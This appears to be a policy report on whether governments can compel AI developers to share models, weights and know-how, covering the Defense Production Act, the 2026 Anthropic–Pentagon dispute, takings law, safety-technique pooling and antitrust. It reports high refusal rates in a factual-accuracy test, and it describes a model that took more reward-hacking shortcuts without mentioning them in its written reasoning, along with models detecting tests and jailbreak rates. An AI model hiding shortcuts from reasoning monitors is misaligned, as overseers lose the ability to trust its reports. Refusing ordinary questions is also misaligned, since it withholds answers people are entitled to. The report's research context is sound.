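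The second successor model is a better test than the first, because the records might already contain enough tested but unused ideas for one improvement. After using those up, the team would need judgement of its own. The evaluator should also list every question the outside team wanted to ask the original staff. Even with a full published description of the TEA laser, the American laboratory telephoned its authors before it started building.

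## Does the law let a state compel AI companies to share?

A company that wanted to build the next version of another developer's model would need the weights, the records and probably some of the staff's time. American law gives the government no clear way to order a developer to hand any of these to a competitor. The government's claim is stronger when it only wants to use a model itself, as in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

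An order to "share" could mean four different things:

- **Use of an existing model.** The developer runs its model for the government, perhaps on terms it dislikes.
- **A changed model.** The developer retrains the model, for example so that it stops refusing certain tasks.
- **A copy of the weights.** The developer hands the file to the government or to another company.
- **Instruction of a rival.** The developer's engineers teach a competitor's staff how they train models.

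### What does the Defense Production Act allow?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War, and it is still the main American law for directing private industry. The Act lets the President issue priority orders, which require a company to fill a government contract before its other orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls this "queue-jumping". An AI developer that received a priority order while short of chips would have to serve the government first. Officials use these orders regularly, including for software.

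The President can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President thinks national defence needs. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. They have rarely used it since, so courts have said little about its limits.

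The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further test, under which the President must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence. This test fits chips better than models, because copying a model's weights doesn't reduce the supply for anyone else. But the statute applies the test to controls on general distribution in the civilian market, and an order to a single developer might not count as such a control.

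Another part of the Act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, to make developers report to officials on their training runs, safety tests and handling of model weights. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government may not publish the information unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The government could therefore use this power to learn a good deal of a developer's codified knowledge, but it is a poor way to get that knowledge to a rival.

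The Act also provides for voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate under government supervision and gain a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. This provision resembles the 1917 pool more than any other part of the Act does. Companies could use it to exchange know-how as well as patents, but no company has to join an agreement.

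The original Act also let the President requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with controls on prices and wages. A few older laws still let the President take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but taking over a plant is different from making its owner share know-how.

### Is the Act still in force?

On 5 December 2026 the Act was in force, but most of it was due to expire six days later. Congress has to keep renewing it, and it has lapsed twice in recent decades, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in the autumn of 2025.

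The latest expiry date was 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved it to 11 December. The bill became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In late November, Congress still had to pass full-year funding or another stopgap by 11 December, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported.

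If the Act lapses, the President will lose the power to issue new priority orders, but companies can still make voluntary agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section governing those agreements among the few that do not expire.

H.R. 7688 would renew the Act until September 2031 and restrict the priority power to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, and Davidson (2026) also proposed attaching its text to a larger bill in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. By mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The restriction would probably not protect an AI developer for long, because a President who wanted to use the Act could declare a national emergency first.

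### What did the government do to AI companies in 2026?

The most serious test began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

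According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

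The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the government chose to exclude it. The threat under the Act was therefore to compel use, and the government did not carry it out.

In 1917 the threat to condemn patents led Wright-Martin to agree to terms. Hegseth had less leverage over a company with many customers outside government, but he also needed less because other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Rozenshtein points out that such a threat can work without going to court, as long as the company believes it.

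On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told military contractors to stop all commercial dealings with the company, including non-military work. His department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March. Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that it had to challenge the designation in two courts because the department relied on two statutes.

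In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She also found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a system, and the statute covers only the risk that an "adversary" might do so. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

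The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute, which covers manipulation by "any person", in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided in September with one judge dissenting. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and that the department could not be sure Claude would perform when needed. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

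The bans and the designations blocked use of Claude but did not give anyone else its weights or Anthropic's methods. The department that had demanded fuller access to Claude later ordered its removal from military systems.

In June the government blocked use again, this time through export controls, when the Commerce Department's licence requirement for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 took both models offline. Export controls are a poor tool for making companies share a technology, because they stop it from reaching people.

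In September, Trump argued that the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws already let the government rein in AI threats. Experts replied that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). This debate, too, was about restraining developers, and in none of these episodes did the government order a company to give a competitor anything.

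### Which demands could the Defense Production Act support?

The government's case is strongest when it asks for something the developer already sells, partly because a Commerce Department regulation normally lets a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The table applies this idea to each demand. The ratings are rough judgements, since no court has ruled on any of the demands.

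| Demand | Does a developer already supply this? | Government's claim under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing model on new terms | Yes, but with limits on use | Fairly strong |
| Changed model | Sometimes, for government users | Doubtful |
| Weights for the government's own use | Sometimes, inside government systems | Arguable |
| Weights for a rival | No, unless it publishes them | Weak |
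| Instruction of a rival | No | Very weak |

In the Anthropic dispute, the government could have argued that Claude without usage limits was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that the limits were part of the product and that it sold Claude to no one without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. Lin found that the two restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither enforce them by technical means nor see how the department used Claude, which also helps the government's case.

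Retraining looks more like a demand for a new product. The Act defines services to include the development of critical technology, so the government could argue that it covers retraining. Some agencies also believe they can force companies to accept contracts for things those companies do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes, replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of officials who claim very large powers under vague laws.

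Both sides could use the evidence in the California case. Anthropic already provides dedicated Claude Gov models for national security users, so the government could argue that a model adapted to its needs is something the company supplies. But Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it, which supports the view that the government would be ordering a new product.

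Anthropic already provides models to the department or its contractors, and it cannot access, change or shut them down after delivery. An order to supply another copy of the weights on the same terms, for the government's own use, would resemble that existing business. Letting officials take the weights apart, retrain them or pass them on would go beyond it.

Giving a developer's weights to a competitor would stretch the allocation power much further. During the Korean War, officials used that power to decide which customers got aluminium. They did not use it to give one producer's plant to another. A power to requisition would have been the natural basis for taking the weights, but Congress let that power lapse.

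The government's best argument for compelling companies to share know-how is the Act's definition of materials, which includes technical information "ancillary to the use" of a product. That phrase could cover the serving code and instructions a recipient needs to run a model. It is much harder to apply to the training recipe or the records of failed experiments, which a recipient needs only if it wants to build another model.

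Teaching a rival is even further from anything the Act describes. Officials could call it a service, but no developer sells it to competitors. The priority power also expressly excludes employment contracts, so an order would bind the company, but the engineers who had the knowledge could resign. Officials would also still face the old problem of proving that someone had taught badly on purpose.

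The government could avoid some of these difficulties by buying rights in advance. Under the standard rules for defence contracts, it can usually pass software to other contractors if it paid for all of the development, and can do so for government purposes if it paid for part. It gets much narrower rights when a company developed the software with its own money, as frontier developers mostly have. A new contract could still require delivery of weights, code and training records for a price, much as the 1917 pool priced aircraft plans. In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring such rights in military AI, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflicted strategy.

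### Why are patents easier to take than secrets?

A federal statute, Section 1498, lets the United States government and its contractors use a patent without the owner's consent, in return for payment. Congress extended it to contractors in 1918, at the navy's request.

The arrangement is simple because the government needs nothing from the owner. The patent already describes the invention, so officials can use it and let a court set the price later. To use a secret, they first have to make the owner hand it over.

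Section 1498 covers only work for the government, so a company could not rely on it to sell a copied product to the public. The section has a similar rule for copyright. If courts decided that copyright protected model weights, the government could still copy them and pay, but it would first need access to them.

There is no such rule for trade secrets. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, so an agency that obtained a training recipe through the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power could not forward it to a competitor without that authority.

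The leading case on payment is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, from 1984. Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data. Congress let the agency consider one company's data when judging a rival's application, if the rival paid, and publish some health and safety data. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, which the Constitution forbids the government to take without just compensation. But the result depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency might use or disclose its data, and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell.

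This suggests a way to compel sharing without paying for it. Congress could require a licence to sell powerful AI models and make disclosure a condition of getting one. Developers would have fair warning, as Monsanto did after 1978.

A later case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), makes that less certain. The government had claimed part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of letting them sell the rest. The Supreme Court said that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could trade for property, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A developer would argue that an AI model is an ordinary product like raisins, while the government would argue that it is more like a pesticide because it can break into computer networks. No federal law requires a general licence to sell a model, so Congress would have to create that requirement before the government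 could make this argument.

Monsanto's rivals also did not receive its data. The agency used the data to assess their products, and the rivals paid for that use. Even under this unusually generous scheme, rivals benefited from some test results, but no one learned how to make a pesticide.

If the government owed compensation, the amount would depend heavily on who received the secret. In the earlier example, a training method was worth $168 million to its owner as long as rivals did not have it. An agency that used the method internally and kept it confidential might owe little more than a licence fee. If it gave the method to every competitor, the owner could claim up to the full $168 million. A court would also have to estimate how long the secret would have lasted, which is much harder than finding a patent's expiry date.

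A President who is willing to pay for private property still needs legal authority to take it. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. The Defense Production Act then still contained its requisition power, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it and called the procedure "much too cumbersome".

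A President who seized model weights today would be in a weaker position than Truman in one respect, because the Act no longer offers even that cumbersome procedure. Lin rejected Anthropic's *Youngstown* argument against Trump's ban, holding that the company had not shown that the President lacked authority to order agencies to stop using its products. That ruling probably would not help a President who wanted to take a company's files, because telling agencies what to stop using is much closer to the President's ordinary work than taking files is.

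### Could a developer refuse on free-speech grounds?

The speech argument is most plausible against forced retraining. If a developer's choices about what its model outputs are like an editor's, an order to change them could force the company to express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some ways of selecting online content are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends to algorithms.

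A developer would have more trouble objecting on free-speech grounds to an order to copy its weights than to an order to teach a competitor. The copy would behave exactly as the original does, so the company wouldn't have to change its message, whereas teaching would require people to speak. American courts often let governments require businesses to disclose facts about their products, but those cases mostly concern warnings and information for consumers, and an order to teach a competitor the company's secrets would be very different.

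The Anthropic rulings show that the government's motives are a more immediate limit. Lin found that officials were punishing criticism, based partly on their public statements. The D.C. Circuit decided that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, and that this did not violate the First Amendment. A sharing order issued after a public quarrel with one company would be easier to challenge than the same order applied to every developer.

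### Do the European Union and China have stronger powers?

The European Union adopted a regulation on compulsory licensing in late 2025, after the Covid-19 pandemic exposed the difficulty of using separate national systems. During a crisis that the EU has formally declared, the European Commission can license a protected invention across the Union, with payment to the owner. The regulation covers patents, utility models (a simpler kind of patent) and certificates that extend patents on medicines and pesticides.

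The regulation does not oblige owners to disclose trade secrets. For frontier AI it would therefore have the same weakness as a patent-only pool.

The EU's AI Act gives officials much better access. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's technical documents, ask for access to source code, and test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If a developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it or restrict the model's sale. These powers are more specific than anything in the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote that law with factories in mind.

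But the AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets. The Commission can learn how a model works to judge its risks, but it has no general right to teach another company how to build it. Developers do have to tell businesses that build the model into their own products about its abilities and limits and how to integrate it, though they can withhold trade secrets.

China's written powers also begin with inspection. Rules on generative AI that took effect in 2023 require providers of services to the public to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request and give them technical help. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Chinese patent law allows compulsory licences in an emergency, but such a licence has the same gap as an American or European one.

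The Chinese state can also influence developers without a formal order. It finances research and computing centres, decides which models companies may offer to the public and holds small stakes with special rights in some technology companies. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. A company that wants permission for its next product has good reason to cooperate with an informal request, and outsiders may never learn of the request.

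It is therefore hard to tell how much of Chinese developers' sharing happens because officials want it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish weights that their competitors can download, but they also gain users and prestige from doing so. Beijing has not announced any order for one leading developer to train another's staff.

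## Can safety techniques be pooled more easily than capabilities?

Many safety techniques would be easier to pool than methods that make models more capable, because a developer can describe them in a few pages and loses little if a competitor uses them. But some work only on the model they were made for, and others would also help a rival build a more capable model. A government that wanted to spread only safety techniques could ask for much less than the weights and training recipe, as long as it knew which techniques were worth having.

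### Which kinds of safety knowledge travel well?

| Kind of knowledge | Main obstacle | What a competitor would still have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published methods | Cost | Adapt the method and pay to run it |
| Test sets | Secrecy | Keep the questions out of its training data |
| Incident reports | Secrecy | Look for the same fault in its own systems |
| Classifiers and their training data | Dependence on one developer's systems | Retrain or adjust them for its own model and rules |
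| Judgement about a particular model | Dependence on one developer's systems | Build up its own |

A published safety method may still be expensive to use. In early 2025 Anthropic described how to train classifiers, models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content. In its tests, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. For a service that spends $100 million a year on computing, that would add nearly $24 million a year, which a licence to use the method would not reduce.

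Test sets are easy to copy, but developers have good reasons to hide them. A set of questions about making biological weapons is dangerous in itself, and any test becomes less useful once developers can train on it.

Incident reports take little effort to write and can help everyone who trains models in a similar way. Companies keep incidents secret because an honest account may embarrass them, lead to lawsuits, or reveal how they train their models.

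A classifier is a file, so it can be copied as easily as a model's weights. But it may suit only the company that made it, because it learned that company's rules from the kinds of requests the company's users send. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text would need retraining before it worked on another model. Sharing the training data could help, but the data may contain customers' conversations that the developer has no right to pass on. OpenAI avoided part of the problem in October 2025 by releasing the weights of a classifier that reads a written policy each time it runs, so another company can give it different rules without retraining it.

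The staff who test a model also learn how it tends to behave, such as which odd answers are harmless and which suggest that it has detected the test. A competitor has little use for this knowledge because its model is different. An outside evaluator, or a government that had received the weights, would need it badly.

### What can a competitor learn from someone else's mistake?

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) is a good example of an incident report that other developers can use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. During one training run, Google accidentally applied its shortcut penalty to this written reasoning. The model discussed 61 per cent fewer shortcuts, but that did not mean it was taking fewer, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to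 36.4 per cent.

A competent developer can use this without visiting Google. It can check whether any part of its training system grades the model's reasoning, and compare the model's disclosures with its behavior. A similarly clear note would have saved months of work for the laser builders who copied an electrode's shape too precisely.

But the basic lesson had been public since March 2025, when OpenAI researchers reported that penalising a model's stated intention to cheat could teach it to hide the intention. Google says it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning, yet its training run still went wrong. Other developers can learn from the new report that the mistake can happen by accident and roughly how much damage it can do, but publishing the report can't ensure that they check their code.

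### What do developers share now?

The main arrangement is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its member firms signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting training data.
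- **Threats**, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as signs that a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or could act without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful research in biology and computer security. The update gives no figures for how much members shared and describes no specific fix that resulted, so outsiders can't judge how useful the exchange has been.

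This voluntary agreement is much narrower than the aircraft pool, and mostly covers what has gone wrong or might go wrong. Its first version covered only forum members. The forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, but Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the start-ups were still outside it in August 2026, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

Developers have also tested one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its safety tests on two Claude models, and Anthropic ran its own on four OpenAI models. Each company relaxed some outer safeguards for the other but did not share its weights. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, and that the reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude in many tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70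 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

The two companies therefore learned about each other's models without exchanging training methods. They also warned that comparing the models fairly was difficult because each company knew its own much better. That October, Anthropic published Petri, a free tool in which one model tests another in simulated conversations, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. A company can use Petri on its own, but someone still has to decide what to test for and whether the results are meaningful.

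### Would automated safety research work on other developers' models?

AI agents can now develop some safety techniques themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., August 2026) describes agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

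Since the models are open, another developer can repeat the work on the same weights. The methods are much less certain to help its own products, because a frontier model is far larger and is trained differently. Researchers also knew how to measure the ten failures already, so the result provides little evidence about failures that nobody has defined yet.

In a fairly cheap experiment, several developers could apply each method unchanged to their own models, then let agents spend a fixed computing budget adapting it. If the unchanged methods worked, they would be worth pooling. If only the adapted ones worked, pooling the tests would be more useful, because each developer's agents could use them to search for a fix that suited its own model.

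Tests would then be more valuable than fixes, contrary to the usual assumption. Developers would also depend heavily on the quality of the tests. Agents that try thousands of changes may find one that improves the score without improving the model's behaviour, and every developer using the same test could make the same mistake.

### Why might a government make companies share?

A company pays for its safety research but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a method costs $20 million to develop, and each company that uses it saves itself $15 million in lawsuits and lost customers and saves the public $100 million. No company would develop the method alone, although the public would gain far more than it cost.

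Some evidence suggests that private incentives are weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that in the past two years all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises. This is an advocacy group's judgement, and a company may sometimes have a good reason to change a commitment. But customers can't easily see how carefully a company tested a model, so they are unlikely to pay much extra for careful testing.

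The least careful developer may also cause most of the danger. Suppose four developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year and a fifth has a 10 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 13.5 per cent. If the four careful developers halve their own risks, it falls to 11.8 per cent. If they instead help the fifth reduce its risk to 1 per cent, it falls to 4.9 per cent. On these invented numbers, spreading existing techniques reduces the danger much more than improving them.

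A right to use a technique might not achieve this, though. The careless developer could already read Anthropic's paper on classifiers and may have decided not to pay for the extra computing. The obstacle is its unwillingness, so a government would have to require it to use some adequate safeguard, as well as requiring others to share.

### What could go wrong?

Some safety methods also make models more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems by asking people which of two examples of behaviour they preferred, partly because it is hard to write down everything people want. OpenAI later used the approach on GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter model. An order to share "safety techniques" in 2020 might therefore have covered one of the most commercially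 valuable methods in the field. Companies would dispute whether such a method was a safety technique or a capability, depending on whether they wanted to obtain it or protect it.

Sharing a safety test can make it worthless. If a model complies with 100 of the test's 1,000 harmful requests, its developer could train it to refuse those 100. The model would then get a perfect score but might comply with new harmful requests as often as before. An independent evaluator can mostly avoid this problem by keeping the questions secret and testing every developer's models, but then the developers receive scores instead of the test.

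Compulsion can also reduce investment. In the earlier example, the safety method costs $20 million to develop and saves each of the five companies $15 million. If they split the cost, each would pay $4 million, and all five would gain even if four of them each spent another $2 million adapting the method. But if the government only ordered the developer to give the method away, the developer would lose $5 million and each of the others would gain $13 million, so every company would wait for another to develop it. Studies of patent pools found a similar danger when members had to share future inventions, although safety research may suffer less because companies earn less from keeping it private.

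Finally, a borrowed safeguard, such as another developer's classifier, may make a company so confident that it releases a more dangerous model and ends up less safe than before. If every company uses the same classifier, one jailbreak could also work on all of them.

### How did pooling go wrong for car makers?

American car makers pooled a protective technology in the 1950s, after scientists had traced much of Los Angeles's severe smog to cars. They began a joint research programme through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another without royalties. The agreement looked public-spirited, since no company could keep a solution to itself.

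In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest car makers, alleging that they had used the arrangement since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution control. The government claimed they had agreed to install new devices only on dates that suited all of them. It said they could have fitted 1962 models nationwide with a device that recycles engine fumes, but agreed to wait until 1963.

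California's experience made the allegation more plausible. In 1964 the car makers told the state that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. California then approved four devices from outside suppliers, which triggered a requirement to fit controls to 1966 models. The car makers then said they could meet the earlier date with their own systems.

The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether they had conspired. The settlement ended the cross-licence, restricted the exchange of confidential research on emissions and required the companies to license the pooled patents royalty-free to anyone.

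The alleged motive makes sense because buyers in the 1950s would not pay much for a cleaner exhaust, so a breakthrough by one company would mainly have given regulators a reason to make all of them pay for it. A company that knew what the others had, and knew that none would move first, could safely do little. AI developers that pooled their safety research could likewise agree on what was "feasible" and present that view to the government. The parallel is weaker where safety helps sell a model, as when a bank wants one that won't leak its customers' data, and strongest for rare disasters that mostly hurt people who aren't the developer's customers.

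### Does antitrust law stop companies from sharing safety techniques?

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak should normally fall into the second group. An agreement to delay a release looks more like a limit on output, and safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because cheap work would be dangerous.

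An article in Just Security describes how this uncertainty delays contact between companies. Engineers who find a problem need to speak to their counterparts quickly, but lawyers must study the facts before approving the contact. In late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and getting an opinion from officials can take months. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article was written by people who helped to develop a bill on the subject, so they had reason to emphasise the problem. It acknowledges that rivalry may also limit cooperation.

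Other lawyers think companies have more freedom than they use. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes already offer some protection. One is voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which carry an antitrust defence. Meserole, in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to share.

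But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development at the possible expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

### What happened to the Senate's antitrust exemption?

On 13 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have protected cooperation on AI security risks. Its text (Congressional Record, 2026) covers weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement, and theft or misuse by hostile states. Companies could exchange information or "assistance" about these risks, and could coordinate delays if they first notified the Attorney General. A company claiming the exemption would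 have to prove it had acted in good faith and exclusively for security.

The amendment defines assistance to include software, hardware, data and personnel. One developer could therefore lend another its engineers, which would transfer tacit knowledge as well as files. The amendment would only permit this help, not require it, and the 1917 aircraft agreement probably didn't require it either.

Its safeguards would also exclude some of the most useful techniques. They would allow no more than an "insubstantial part" of the help to serve purposes other than safety, and would require the recipient to have internal controls to limit other uses. A list of jailbreaks would easily meet these conditions, but a training method that made a model both safer and more capable might not, because the recipient could hardly get the safety gain without the capability gain.

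The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which left it pending without a vote. Ten days later Schiff and Banks introduced a stand-alone bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which expressly added distillation by hostile states and protected both discussions about delaying a model and agreements to do so. Google was among its supporters, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation. The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December.

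By then the argument was mainly about slowing AI down. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration dismissed their request as "moat-digging", a way to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

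The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts in November about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. The government had accused the car makers of doing this. That objection applies much less to sharing a jailbreak or an incident report. Congress might find it easier to protect technical exchange if it considered coordinated slowdowns separately.

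The closest precedent is a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. It followed official guidance in 2014 that had not fully reassured companies. The law is temporary too, and a stopgap measure keeps its protections in force only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

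### Do the 2026 proposals require developers to share with rivals?

The main proposals would make developers disclose more, mostly to the public, evaluators and officials. Anthropic's June 2026 recommendations, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, include published test results and risk reports, reviews by independent evaluators, and a channel for reporting distillation attacks to a government agency. An accompanying essay of the same title by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds prompt reporting of safety incidents. Neither the recommendations nor the essay's list of measures would require a developer to give a competitor a safety technique. The closest is a suggestion that government and industry develop safeguards together so that more people can safely use models' cyber abilities.

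OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* treats developers' voluntary commitments and government testing before release as foundations for a national system. This too would give officials information they could use to warn other companies about a danger, but those companies would still need a method for dealing with it.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers report to the government on how far AI is automating their own research, both every quarter and whenever this changes materially. The filings would be confidential, but the government would publish a yearly report combining them. Competitors would see the general trend but not how any one company had automated its research.

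The same plan could spread safety techniques indirectly. Government-accredited private verifiers would check developers' practices and contribute what they learned to the next federal standards. Suppose a verifier found that one company had a reliable way to stop its training system from grading a model's reasoning. The next standard could require every developer to have an equally reliable safeguard without revealing the first company's code. Each developer would have to work out its own version, which would take longer than copying the code, but even the least careful developer could no longer ignore the problem.

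## What terms would a forced AI pool need in order to transfer know-how?

To spread methods as well as standards, a government would need an order that a reluctant company could not satisfy with paperwork. A developer could hand over a million files and answer every question literally, yet still leave out the few facts that matter. Officials who had never trained a model would struggle to notice the omission.

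### How do willing companies sell know-how?

Companies that license an invention often still need the inventor's help after signing. *Tacit Knowledge and the Structure of License Contracts* cites a 2008 survey of the biomedical industry in which 70 per cent of licensed inventions needed significant redesign and development after signing, and therefore more contact with the inventor.

Either side can cheat at that stage. A seller that has already been paid has little reason to spend time teaching, while a buyer that pays afterwards may learn what it wanted and then refuse to pay. Mendi (2007) notes that these problems are milder for codified, patented technology, because a contract can describe it and the law limits copying.

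Arora (1995), in *Licensing Tacit Knowledge*, shows how a simple contract can solve both problems by selling know-how together with a patent. The buyer pays part of the price at the start and the rest after the seller has helped, and it loses the patent licence if it doesn't pay the rest. The buyer can tell whether the help was good, even if it couldn't prove this to a court.

Suppose a technology is worth $100 million to a buyer with both the licence and the know-how, and $40 million with the licence alone. The know-how alone is worth $30 million, because the buyer would have to work around the patent. Teaching costs the seller $10 million. The buyer pays $10 million at the start and owes another $60 million later. When that second payment falls due, the buyer's choices are worth the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

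| | Buyer pays the $60 million | Buyer gives up the licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller has taught | 40 | 30 |
| Seller has not taught | −20 | 0 |

The buyer therefore pays if the seller has taught it and walks away otherwise. If the seller teaches, it keeps $50 million of the second payment after costs. If it skipped the lessons and tried to renegotiate, it could get at most $40 million, the value of the bare licence. Any second payment between $50 million and $70 million would work. If the payment were lower, the seller would do better to skip the lessons, and if it were higher, the buyer would keep the know-how and give up the licence.

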